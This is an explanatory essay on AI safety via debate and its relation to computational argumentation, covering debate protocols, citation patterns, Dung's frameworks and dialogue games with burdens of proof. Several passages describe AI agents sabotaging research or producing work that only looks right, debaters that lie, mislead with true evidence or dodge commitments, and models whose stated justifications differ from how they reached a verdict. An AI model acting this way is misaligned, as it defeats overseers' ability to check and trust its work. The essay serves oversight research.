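# AI Safety via Debate and Computational Argumentation

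## AI debate and computational argumentation in outline

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their human supervisors. Two systems argue over a question, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which one won, and the winner is rewarded in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Computational argumentation is an older branch of artificial intelligence with roots in philosophy and law. Its researchers write arguments in formal languages, work out which of them survive objections, and design rules for people or programs to follow when they argue.

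### The oversight problem

AI companies train language models partly by reward. People rate a model's answers or compare them in pairs, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how well people can do this. A person can label a photograph or steer a robot gripper to a block, so a machine can learn these tasks by copying people. Few people could control a robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. Other tasks are harder still, because a person can't tell whether the finished work is right even with an explanation.

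AI agents now do a good deal of work that people can't check at a glance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of AI debate, gives the example of an agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Grading the result would mean checking the data, the code and the choice of statistical model, which might take as long as a researcher would have needed to do the project. If the grader skims instead, training rewards work that looks right, and the agent learns to produce such work whether or not it is correct. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider the more serious case of an agent inside an AI company that sabotages research, for instance by producing false results.

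Debate is one proposed approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Another is recursive reward modelling, which breaks a task into subproblems.

### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an example about choosing a holiday. A person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice picks Alaska and Bob picks Bali, and they then take turns making short statements. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind, or until it reaches a fixed limit. The judge then names a winner,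 following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one system gains, the other loses. Alice therefore has a strong incentive to look for flaws in Bob's answer. The systems learn by self-play, as earlier programs learned Go and chess. They debate during training, and afterwards a system can give its answer without a debate.

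Irving and colleagues describe all the possible arguments and counterarguments as a tree, far too large to show to a person, and a debate follows one path through it. In the debate between Alaska and Bali, a system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. A system can also win by exposing a single bad argument when its opponent has made several, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks for the arguments they leave unanswered. One path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both players are strong. A novice cannot judge a champion's move in Go, but can count the score after two champions play the game out. Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge with modest computing power, watching perfect players, can settle questions far beyond what that judge could check alone.

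In the 2018 version, neither system has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Other versions assign each debater a side. Samuel Bowman (2023) described one in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. The question has two possible answers, and each debater must defend the one it is assigned. The judge reports a level of confidence, and at 75 percent for answer A, debater A receives a small reward and debater B a small penalty. Debaters must support their factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. A judge who finds neither case complete can stay at 50-50.

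A listener asked Bowman why he did not use something closer to peer review, where a reviewer criticises a claim without having to defend a view he thinks false. Bowman answered that people can usually assume a colleague believes what he argues for, but that it would be unwise to assume this of a language model. He thought a better comparison was a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

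### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They reason that a liar has to make the lie fit everything else the opponent can point to. They tried the game informally with human players. Two players see a photograph of a cat, the judge does not, and each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a certain small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed the picture shows a dog, cannot concede this and says the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing explanations, and when these run out, the honest player reveals the deciding pixel.

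If lying is the harder job, one hope is that both systems would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Another is that training by self-play might get close to that equilibrium and produce systems about as capable as those trained without any safety measures.

All of this is conjecture. The researchers who proposed debate called it an "empirical" question whether the central claim holds in a given setting. They were particularly worried about the judge, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge strongly believes, Bob may never find a premise the judge will accept. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate as a formal game. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) deals with debaters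 who mislead without lying, by presenting truthful evidence in a misleading frame.

The matter is still unsettled, though *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) are less opposed than their titles suggest. The first compared judgments before and after a debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 percent. The second compared debate with other ways of grading a stronger model's answer. Seven years after the original proposal, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketched a safety case based on debate. It needs debaters that do not hold back good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, a protocol that defeats arguments whose flaws nobody can find in reasonable time, and human judgments reliable enough to build on. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could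 yet make a strong case for a system's safety on that basis.

### Where computational argumentation came from

Computational argumentation, the older field, began with a shortcoming of deductive logic, in which a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. But in everyday reasoning, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. AI researchers call this non-monotonic reasoning. It became a popular subject around 1980, and later that decade some researchers began to treat it as a competition between arguments.

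Henry Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, credits the philosopher John Pollock with what is arguably the first mature system, published in 1987. Pollock had the idea in 1979 but kept it to himself because, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested." He distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. One is to argue for the opposite conclusion, as the penguin argument does. The other is to show that the reason given does not support the conclusion in this case. For example, if an object looks red but is under a red lamp, its appearance no longer shows that it is red, though the lamp does not show that it is some other colour.

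Phan Minh Dung's 1995 argumentation framework ignores the internal structure of arguments. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. A semantics is a rule for selecting the arguments that can be accepted together. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. A patient's high blood pressure is an equally good reason to prescribe diuretics or betablockers, but only one can be given. The patient also has emphysema, which rules out betablockers, so the argument for diuretics is accepted.

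Dung's framework assumes a fixed body of information, but when two people argue, each knows things the other does not and chooses what to bring up. Medieval scholars studied rules for such disputes, and Prakken traces the modern study to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who described formal dialogue systems, or dialogue games, in 1970 and 1971. A dialogue game specifies the moves a speaker may make (claim something, ask why, give a reason, concede, retract) and the consequences of each move. A claim becomes one of the speaker's commitments, which the speaker must defend when challenged or withdraw. Commitments need not match beliefs. A guilty defendant may be publicly committed to his innocence, and the rules can require him to keep his story consistent without anyone knowing what he believes.

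### Persuasion, inquiry and negotiation

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six basic types in 1995, and their scheme spread into AI, law, medicine and education. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, defines each by how it starts and what it is for. (He adds a seventh, discovery dialogue, which other researchers proposed in 2001.)

| Type | Starting point | What each participant wants | Purpose of the whole |
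|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | To win the other over | To resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | To find and verify evidence | To prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get what they most want | A settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | Someone lacks information | To get or give it | To exchange information |
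| Deliberation | A practical choice | To find the best course of action | To coordinate goals and actions |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hit out at the other | To bring the deeper conflict into the open |

The stock example of a persuasion dialogue is a conversation about a car, which Prakken (2005) works through move by move in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*. Paul says his car is very safe. Olga asks why, and he says it has an airbag. She concedes the airbag but brings up newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause. He replies that newspapers are unreliable on technology, so she objects instead that the car's top speed is very high. Each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it.

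In an inquiry, participants pool what they know to answer a question, and nobody has a side to defend. For example, several health professionals looking after the same patient may each know something the others do not, and combine their knowledge to work out what is wrong. Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter built a formal model of this kind of exchange. In their model, an exchange succeeds if the participants reach the conclusion that a single agent with all their beliefs would reach.

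In a negotiation, interests matter more than truth. Walton describes a contractor and a homeowner negotiating the price of a new basement. If the contractor has to convince the homeowner that the building code requires walls of a certain thickness, their negotiation temporarily becomes a persuasion dialogue, and the contractor takes on a burden of proof that he did not have while they were discussing price.

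### Law, software agents and text

Law suited the field from the start, since lawyers already argue under rules and courts write down their reasons. Two influential early programs, HYPO and its successor CATO, modelled how lawyers in common-law countries argue from past decisions. They generated the debate that good lawyers might have had, without computing a winner. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game modelled the stage of a civil case at which the parties find out what they disagree about. In 2017 Atkinson and colleagues reported that no such program was in everyday legal use, which they attributed partly to lawyers billing by the hour. From the 1990s, the dialogue games were also taken up by researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different goals have to deal with one another. These researchers built on earlier work by Katia Sycara on labour negotiation, where an offer can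 come with a threat, such as a strike, or a reward, such as more pay for working weekends.

Argument mining is a separate task, although it often appears under the same heading. Its programs find arguments in ordinary prose and work out which of them support or attack which. Given a passage from an online debate about random breath tests for drivers, for example, a mining system should mark the arguments and link them. Even careful human readers may disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins. Early systems used statistical classifiers trained on hand-annotated texts, while newer work such as *AMELIA* (2025) adapts large language models to the task. Formal argumentation starts with arguments and attacks that have already been identified. AI debaters write ordinary prose, so applying Dung's theory to a transcript would first require argument mining, or a person doing the same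 work.

### What the older field might offer

An AI debate appears to be a persuasion dialogue with an audience. In Walton's account of the burden of proof, a speaker who makes a claim and cannot defend it looks weak to the third party weighing both sides, and may lose by default. A designer of AI debates would like that effect. Some argumentation researchers have also used game theory to look for protocols under which participants gain nothing by lying or withholding information, which is close to what Irving and colleagues hope for.

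However, AI debate needs both dialogue and strategy, and Prakken considers the theory of inference mature but the study of dialogue a collection of separate systems with few general results, and the work on strategy preliminary. Supervision may also have less to do with winning than the word "debate" suggests. Prakken thought his own framework better suited to "verbal struggles" than to investigation, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a cooperative procedure that reduces a disagreement to points a weak judge can verify. That procedure seems closer to the example of the health professionals than to that of Paul and Olga.

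Computational argumentation might therefore give AI debate a theory of which arguments should win, warnings about how clever debaters win with arguments that shouldn't, or tools for keeping a debate orderly. Or it might address a different problem, since it studies arguments that are already formalized, while AI debate is a way of training AI systems to be honest in front of a judge who can be fooled.

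## What the two fields have said about each other

The researchers who developed AI debate cited very little computational argumentation. The main exception is a 2019 paper that recommended one part of the field and set another aside. Argumentation researchers were slow to cite AI debate, and when they did, they often meant a different kind of debate. None seems to have complained in print that debate researchers ignored their work.

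### What the debate papers cite

Irving and colleagues list 33 references in the original proposal, none of them on computational argumentation. Most concern machine learning and games such as Go. Seven are about human reasoning, mainly how people's beliefs interfere with their logic, and one, an episode of the radio programme Radiolab, is about debate as people practise it.

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked for help from outside machine learning. They proposed testing how well people judge debates by having humans fill every role until AI systems could argue well enough. Their list of 58 works again has nothing on formal argumentation, though it comes closer. It includes a Bayesian account of fallacies, a study of argument mapping (drawing an argument's structure as a diagram), a system in which crowd workers debate labels they disagree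 on, and Schopenhauer's *The Art of Being Right*, a manual of tricks for winning disputes.

Irving and Askell admitted to a "lack of experience outside of ML", and argumentation researchers had worked for decades on some of their questions for social scientists. They asked, for instance, whether debates would be easier to judge under some restriction on tone, such as keeping to calm, factual statements. Someone trained on Hamblin's dialogue games would probably think first about restricting the moves, and about whether a speaker may retract one.

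The same issue came up in practice in an informal debate recorded in their appendix. Two experts, Blue and Red, debated how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem. One of them was trying to lie, and every judge identified which one. The organisers did not let the debaters take back moves, "mostly to save time", because an earlier debate with rewinding had lasted many hours. Blue objected that Red claimed to have given exact quantities for his algorithm but also claimed that its full description was too big to write down. Blue was holding Red to his commitments, though neither debater used that word.

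One of the 53 works that Buhl and colleagues list in their 2025 safety case concerns structured argument. It is a 2014 paper by Robin Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova, from a workshop on software reliability, about a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". A diagram in this notation breaks a claim about a system's safety into narrower claims and ends in evidence such as test results or proofs. A writer who splits a claim normally has to add a side-claim explaining why the parts are enough. Red ovals mark "defeaters", hypothetical claims that would undermine the evidence if true.

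Pollock also used the word "defeater", but the similarity is limited. Buhl and colleagues use the diagram to present their own case for trusting a system trained by debate, while the AI debaters still argue in ordinary prose. The writer also has to explain why a defeater does not matter, whereas a program could use one of Dung's semantics to compute which arguments survive.

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* is the exception. Two of its 16 references are works on argumentation, one by Dung and one by Prakken.

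| Paper | References | On computational argumentation | Nearest other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | 33 | 0 | Psychology of belief and logic |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | 58 | 0 | Fallacies, argument mapping, crowdsourced argument |
| Kovařík and Carey, 2019 | 16 | 2 | Finding convincing evidence in text |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 | 53 | 0 | Claims, arguments, evidence notation |

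Irving co-wrote three of these four papers, so the counts are better evidence about one group of researchers than about everyone who has worked on AI debate. They also measure only citations, and a researcher can know a literature well but find nothing in it to cite.

### The 2019 exception

Kovařík and Carey knew that logicians, computer scientists and lawyers had studied persuasion at length. They recommended Prakken's 2006 introduction to formal persuasion dialogues, which describes "a language particularly suitable for our purposes". They wrote that Dung's frameworks seemed "less relevant", partly because the frameworks take the structure of arguments as given. Their dismissal is reasoned but short and hedged, and it covers only part of the field.

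A debater who makes a general claim early on can contradict it later, and Kovařík and Carey wrote that commitments of this kind "seem critical for the success of debate". To model them, they also wanted to use what Prakken calls effect rules, which specify how each move changes what a speaker is committed to. For the rest of the model, they suggested a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them, where a debater's claim would give the value of one variable. They admitted that such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

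An early paper on AI debate identified dialogue games as the useful part of argumentation theory, but the advice does not seem to have spread widely. Six years later, Buhl and colleagues cited neither Prakken nor Kovařík and Carey.

### How argumentation researchers came to cite AI debate

The apparent neglect was mutual. *Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation*, by Yu, van der Torre and Markovich, sets out the field's open problems, drawing on its handbook, its journal *Argument & Computation* and the proceedings of its COMMA (Computational Models of Argument) conferences. The paper cites work up to 2024, including several papers on chatbots, but not Irving and colleagues' proposal.

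Yet they describe a problem close to the one AI debate is meant to solve. Chatbots often present falsehoods as facts, they write, and people find the errors hard to detect and tend to follow a chatbot's logic when it gives them a finished answer. They propose having the chatbot ask questions. Walton and others catalogued 65 basic argumentation schemes, common patterns of argument such as the appeal to expert opinion, and attached to each a set of critical questions that test its weak points. A chatbot could put these questions to its user, or keep asking why until a claim has a justification. Unlike AI debate, the proposal has no second chatbot with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes.

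When Yu and colleagues discuss how to control an AI system, they mostly ask whose norms it should follow. Their example comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective or a girl from drowning. The detective wants it to save the girl because he expects her to live longer, but in the chapter's version the robot knows that she has incurable cancer. An "ethical governor" called Jiminy builds arguments from each party's norms, finds the conflicts and sometimes decides whose norms take precedence. It can also let the parties try to persuade each other, or have them pool what they know, in which case they may agree to save the detective. The parties want different things, but none of them has a motive to lie about the cancer. In an AI debate, the main difficulty for the judge is that a debater may have a motive to lie.

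By December 2025 the debate proposal had reached a leading argumentation group at Imperial College London. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) call Irving and colleagues' paper "pioneering" and, two paragraphs later, introduce Dung's frameworks. They use argumentation theory to interpret how a single language model decides whether a statement is true. The model processes text in layers, and they treat its internal state at each layer, for each of the last few pieces of text, as an argument for or against the statement. They then combine the arguments using a relative of Dung's framework in which arguments have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack each other.

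Chen and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a plan to play football this afternoon, which starts with a strength of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The possibility of rain counts against the plan at −0.5, but a weak forecast of dry weather, at 0.1, reduces that objection to −0.35. The prospect of fun supports the plan at 0.6. The plan ends with a strength of 0.62. When applied to the language model LLaMA-13B, the method matched the model's answers up to 97 percent of the time. High disagreement among the arguments, especially in the middle layers, was the strongest predictor of a false statement by the model. They concede that simpler methods match a model's answers about as well.

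They say that "argument" is a metaphor in latent debate, where nobody tries to win and there is no judge. They also group Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper with methods that reduce false answers by having several language models discuss a question. However, that paper proposed a way to train AI systems under supervision, and its experiment involved no language models.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, makes a similar slip. He sorts the ways of combining language models into four groups and puts Irving and colleagues under "voting", where systems answer independently and a majority or a judge chooses. But Irving and colleagues' debaters answer each other, and in his next section Prakash correctly describes their paper as a proposal for scalable oversight. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) dates the recent surge of interest in debate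 to work showing that language models do better at mathematics and factual questions after criticising each other's answers. Much of the recent literature uses "debate" to mean this kind of mutual criticism.

### Objections to AI debate

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), who use argumentation theory, argue in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that AI debate is poorly suited to contested questions. Testing whether debate works requires knowing which debater was right, and on a hard moral question nobody does. They add that the usual experiments force one debater to defend a wrong answer, which makes that debater less persuasive and more likely to concede.

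They propose to measure how well a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified which of Walton's schemes an answer relied on and rewrote that scheme's critical questions to fit the case. The model under test answered them, and two judge models marked its answers on whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. All nine models scored well above the minimum. But every model whose reasoning they could examine reached its verdict with one scheme and justified it with another in at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

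The objection is fair as a point about testing, but it doesn't show that a debate needs a known answer to run, since the method exists for cases where the judge doesn't have one. Irving and Askell had also suggested a test that requires knowing only part of the truth. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, varying only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so an experimenter could check whether debate reduces the bias. Such a test would be harder with the dilemmas that Henselmans and colleagues chose for their ambiguity.

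Henselmans and colleagues also want something different from an argument than the debate researchers do. Under the scoring scheme, a utilitarian and a believer in strict moral duties can both score well while reaching opposite verdicts. This is useful to someone who wants AI systems to be accountable for their decisions, but less useful to a supervisor who needs to know whether a piece of research is sabotaged.

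Still, the paper by Henselmans and colleagues connects the two literatures at one point. Walton and Krabbe held that a dialogue is pointless with someone who never commits to anything or never retracts. The paper links the failure to commit with a 2020 report by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano on debate experiments, in which dishonest debaters avoided committing themselves and steered away from the weak parts of their case.

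Prakash objects that language models argue in free text, with "no typed grammar" to distinguish a proposal from a challenge. He defines 14 types of move and says what replies some of them invite. A challenge, for example, invites the other side to defend, refine, update or concede. He credits the idea of typed moves to speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking. Dialogue games like the one in Prakken's car example have had typed moves since the 1970s. Prakash's complaint about current language models is fair, but argumentation researchers had already worked on the problem.

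Prakash's results give mixed support for adding structure. On 40 non-routine tasks, his system scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate. However, a single model beat the system by 0.60 points on overall quality, and the system used about 62 times as much text. Prakash could not separate the effect of the typed moves from the effects of the system's other parts.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* identifies the opposite shortcoming in a system that combines a language model with ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments from premises and rules. That system uses formal arguments but has only one reasoner and no opponent. Sanjay Modgil and colleagues, who work on argumentation, question whether debate should be a contest and propose joint inquiry instead.

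### Why the gap exists

Henselmans and colleagues dispute what debate can be used for, and Prakash wants better rules, but none of this is a complaint that one field has neglected the other. Someone may well have made that complaint at a COMMA conference or on an internet forum, but the published case for it is inferred from bibliographies, and what they show has ordinary explanations.

The two groups publish in different places. Irving and Askell published in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. Buhl and colleagues cite four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss unfinished work. A machine-learning researcher would have had little reason to open the proceedings of COMMA, a conference on computational argumentation.

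The two fields also use different mathematics. Debate researchers borrowed theirs from complexity theory, where powerful "provers" try to convince a "verifier" with limited time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, two provers disagree about the output of a computer program. One states what the program's memory held halfway through the run, and the other says which half contains the error. They repeat this with that half, and so on, until a single step is left for the verifier to check. A run of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. Because the verifier can always check the step that remains, the provers don't need a theory of which arguments defeat which.

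Later papers have kept to related mathematics. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites work on circuits, randomised computation and communication complexity, and its co-author Ilan Newman wrote one of the cited papers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites economists on mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested players a reason to act as the designer wants. This mathematical focus explains the theoretical papers better than the experiments in which language models argue in prose, since rules about commitments or the burden of proof could apply to those arguments.

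Timing probably mattered as well. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that programs for open-ended dialogue were still far from human performance. In their one experiment, the debaters revealed single pixels of handwritten digits to a judge that was also a program. Walton's schemes would have been no use there, because a pixel has no premises to question. Once language models could argue in prose, many researchers took up debate to get better answers from them. Argumentation researchers who turned to language models found the 2018 paper cited in that literature, which may be why Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce false answers.

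## The case that argumentation research already had the parts

By 2008, argumentation researchers had already developed some of what the designers of AI debate needed: an exact definition of which arguments survive an exchange of objections, a game for finding those arguments, rules that hold speakers to what they have said, and a model of a judge who rules on the burden of proof. When a team at OpenAI tested debate with human players in 2019, it arrived at several of the same rules by trial and error.

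### Which arguments survive

To see Dung's framework of arguments and attacks at work, take three arguments about a bridge.

- A: The bridge is safe, because an inspector passed it.
- B: The inspector was not certified.
- C: The register shows that the inspector held a valid certificate.

Suppose argument A is that a bridge is safe because an inspector approved it, and argument B is that the inspector is uncertified. B attacks A, and a third argument, C, attacks B. In Pollock's terms, B undercuts A, because an uncertified inspector's approval is a poor reason to think the bridge is safe, but his lack of a certificate doesn't show that it is unsafe.

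*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses frameworks to help language models weigh conflicting evidence, and it gives the standard definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The set containing only C defends A, because B is A's only attacker and C attacks B. Every set, including the empty set, defends an argument that has no attackers.

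The grounded extension is the set reached by starting with the empty set and repeatedly collecting every argument the current set defends, until nothing changes.

| Step | Set so far | Arguments it defends | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | C | Nothing attacks C, while A and B each have an attacker that the empty set cannot answer |
| 2 | C | A and C | C attacks B, the only attacker of A |
| 3 | A and C | A and C | Nothing changes, so the procedure stops |

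The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is conflict-free. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, so two people who agree on the arguments and the attacks must reach the same result.

They can still learn something that overturns it. Suppose D is the argument that a clerk copied the register entry from another inspector's file. D attacks C and nothing attacks D. The first step now yields D alone, the second adds B (since D attacks C), and the procedure stops at {B, D}. Nobody has withdrawn A or C, but neither is accepted any longer, so the case for the bridge fails. This is non-monotonic reasoning, done by a procedure that a computer or a person can follow.

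The example assumes that C attacks B but B does not attack C. Since the two contradict each other, this amounts to deciding that the register outweighs whatever reason there was for B. If they are equally strong, each attacks the other, and every argument has an attacker. The first step then finds nothing to accept, so the grounded extension is empty. Grounded semantics is cautious because, when neither of two conflicting arguments is stronger, it accepts neither of them, nor anything that depends on which one is right.

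### The same answer from a game

Two people can also reach the grounded extension by arguing. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes the grounded discussion game, which has four moves. The proponent says that an argument has to be the case, and the opponent replies that some attacker of it can be the case. The opponent must concede an argument when she has no attacker left against it, and must retract one of her attackers when she has conceded an argument that attacks it. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes his original argument.

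Suppose a city engineer is defending the bridge against a sceptical councillor. He says that A has to be the case, and she replies that B can be. He then says that C has to be the case. She has no objection to C, so she concedes it, which forces her to retract B. Without B, she concedes A, and the engineer wins.

If D is available, the councillor answers C with D, the engineer has no reply, and she does not concede A. If B and C attack each other, she answers C by repeating B. The game ends when anyone repeats an argument, so she again does not concede A and the engineer loses. In all three versions, the engineer wins exactly when the extension contains A.

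The match holds for every framework, because the game is both sound and complete for grounded semantics. A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the other player does. Soundness means that the proponent has a winning strategy only for arguments in the grounded extension, so a competent opponent can stop any other argument. Completeness means that he has a winning strategy for every argument in the extension. Either player can still lose a game he could have won if he plays carelessly, as the engineer does if he forgets about the register.

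Irving and colleagues wanted this sort of game, in which the result of good play on one line of argument lets a judge draw conclusions about all the lines that nobody played. A theorem establishes this property for Dung's frameworks, but it assumes that the arguments and attacks are fixed before play begins.

The game also runs as software. Bowers and colleagues' program includes a model of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case in which two men claimed the same baseball. The model has 77 arguments and 24 attacks between them. One argument relies on Popov's testimony that he had full control of the ball, and another undercuts it on the ground that his testimony was inconsistent. Users can click on a conclusion to see the challenges an opponent could raise and the proponent's replies, or switch off an assumption to see which conclusions change. A language model translates the user's plain English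 into formal rules, but a separate program that uses no language model works out which arguments stand.

### Rules for a live argument

In the grounded discussion game, both players know every argument from the start. In real disputes, people introduce arguments as they speak, and there must be rules for what they may say next. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) reviewed a quarter-century of such rule systems and set out what they have in common.

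A system needs two languages. The topic language contains statements about the matter in dispute, such as "the bridge is safe". The communication language contains the usual moves of a dialogue game, and often also a move that asks whether the other person accepts a statement. The protocol determines which moves a speaker may make at each point. Effect rules determine how each move changes the speaker's commitments, and outcome rules determine who has won. A dialogue may also have a context, a body of knowledge that neither side may dispute, such as the law in a legal case.

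Under the effect rules, claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's commitments, retracting removes it, and asking why changes nothing. Giving reasons commits the speaker to those reasons. When the engineer claims that the bridge is safe and explains that an inspector passed it, he is committed to both statements. When the councillor objects that the inspector was not certified, she is committed to that statement, and the engineer may ask her to back it up.

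Systems differ in how they treat commitments. In Walton and Krabbe's, a speaker must resolve contradictions among his commitments if the other side demands it, and must defend his assertions but not his concessions. In Jim Mackenzie's 1979 system, silence implies consent, so a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it.

Prakken's own system relies more on replies than on commitments. Each reply attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it, as in the exchange between Paul and Olga. *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a later version of his review, lists the possible replies.

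| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim something | Ask why | Concede the claim |
| Ask why | Give an argument | Retract the claim |
| Give an argument | Ask why a premise holds, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede a premise or the conclusion |
| Concede or retract | None | None |

The replies form a tree, and every move in it is either in or out. A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out, so a move with no replies is in. Otherwise it is out. The person who made the opening claim is winning when that claim is in, and otherwise the other side is winning.

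The bridge dialogue shows how this works. The engineer claims that the bridge is safe, the councillor asks why, he cites the inspector, she denies that the inspector was certified, and he cites the register. Nobody has answered his point about the register, so it is in. That puts her objection out, his argument from the inspection in, her question out and his claim in, so he is currently winning and the councillor moves next.

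Here, a move is relevant if defeating the move it answers would make the speaker the current winner. The councillor's attack on the register is relevant because, without the register, her objection would stand again and the engineer's claim would fail. But suppose she had instead asked whether the inspector really passed the bridge, and the engineer had withdrawn that premise. His argument from the inspection would then be permanently defeated, and any further defence of the inspector's certificate would be irrelevant because it could no longer rescue the claim. In a free-form debate, the judge has to spot such irrelevant moves unaided.

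Two-person persuasion under these rules is zero-sum, and Prakken thought this might be the main feature that separates it from inquiry and deliberation. He left how to play well out of the rules. His definitions allow for strategies, but he regarded them as part of the theory of the players.

### Burdens of proof and the judge

Persuasion dialogues usually have two parties and no judge, so nobody can make either party admit to being wrong. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, pointed out that in court the plaintiff and the defendant try to persuade a third person, who will decide the case even if they disagree. He added that person to his model, along with a formal treatment of the burden of proof.

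His example is an invented case based loosely on Dutch civil law. A plaintiff demands 500 euros for goods he delivered under a signed contract. The defendant says the signature is not his, and the plaintiff asks him why not. The judge intervenes because someone who relies on a signature must prove it genuine if the other side disputes it. The plaintiff produces three known signatures of the defendant's that look the same, and the defendant produces one that looks different. The defendant adds that he was insane when he signed, and supports this with an official-looking court document. The judge puts the burden of proving the document a forgery on the plaintiff, who offers a laboratory report, but the judge excludes it because it arrived too late. The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known of the insanity because the defendant looked normal. The judge accepts the signature but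 rejects the claim, since the plaintiff could have checked the court's register.

"Burden of proof" has three meanings in this story. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence on a point now, and the judge assigns it twice, in the rulings on the signature and the court document. The burden of persuasion determines who loses a point if the evidence on it ends up balanced. Lawyers also speak of a tactical burden, which nobody assigns. It falls on whichever party would lose if the case stopped at that moment, and in Prakken's model it passes back and forth as moves switch between "in" and "out".

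The burden of persuasion can change the result even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the register and the evidence against the inspector are equally strong. If the engineer has to prove that the inspector was certified, he fails, and so does the argument for the bridge. If the councillor has to prove that the inspector was not certified, her objection fails and the bridge passes. For a bridge, most people would put the burden on the engineer, because closing a sound bridge does less harm than opening a dangerous one.

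The standard of proof is separate from the burden. It sets how much proof the party with the burden must supply, and it is higher in criminal courts than in civil ones. Prakken's model represents the standard by comparing arguments. The party with the burden of persuasion must produce arguments that defeat the opposing ones without being defeated in return, so a tie is not enough. The judge must also ask whether an argument would be strong enough if nobody opposed it, and the plaintiff's argument about looking normal failed that test.

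The judge in this model has limited powers, which differ between the pleadings and the decision. During the pleadings he can exclude a move, assign the burden of production, end the stage or do nothing, after which the turn passes to whichever party is currently losing. During the decision he can only make arguments. He can argue against a premise he thinks is false, undercut a step he thinks is weak, or give a reason for preferring one of two conflicting arguments. An argument he doesn't address keeps its standing. If the defendant has conceded the claim or the plaintiff has withdrawn it, the judge must end the case and cannot change the result.

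### What OpenAI's researchers rebuilt

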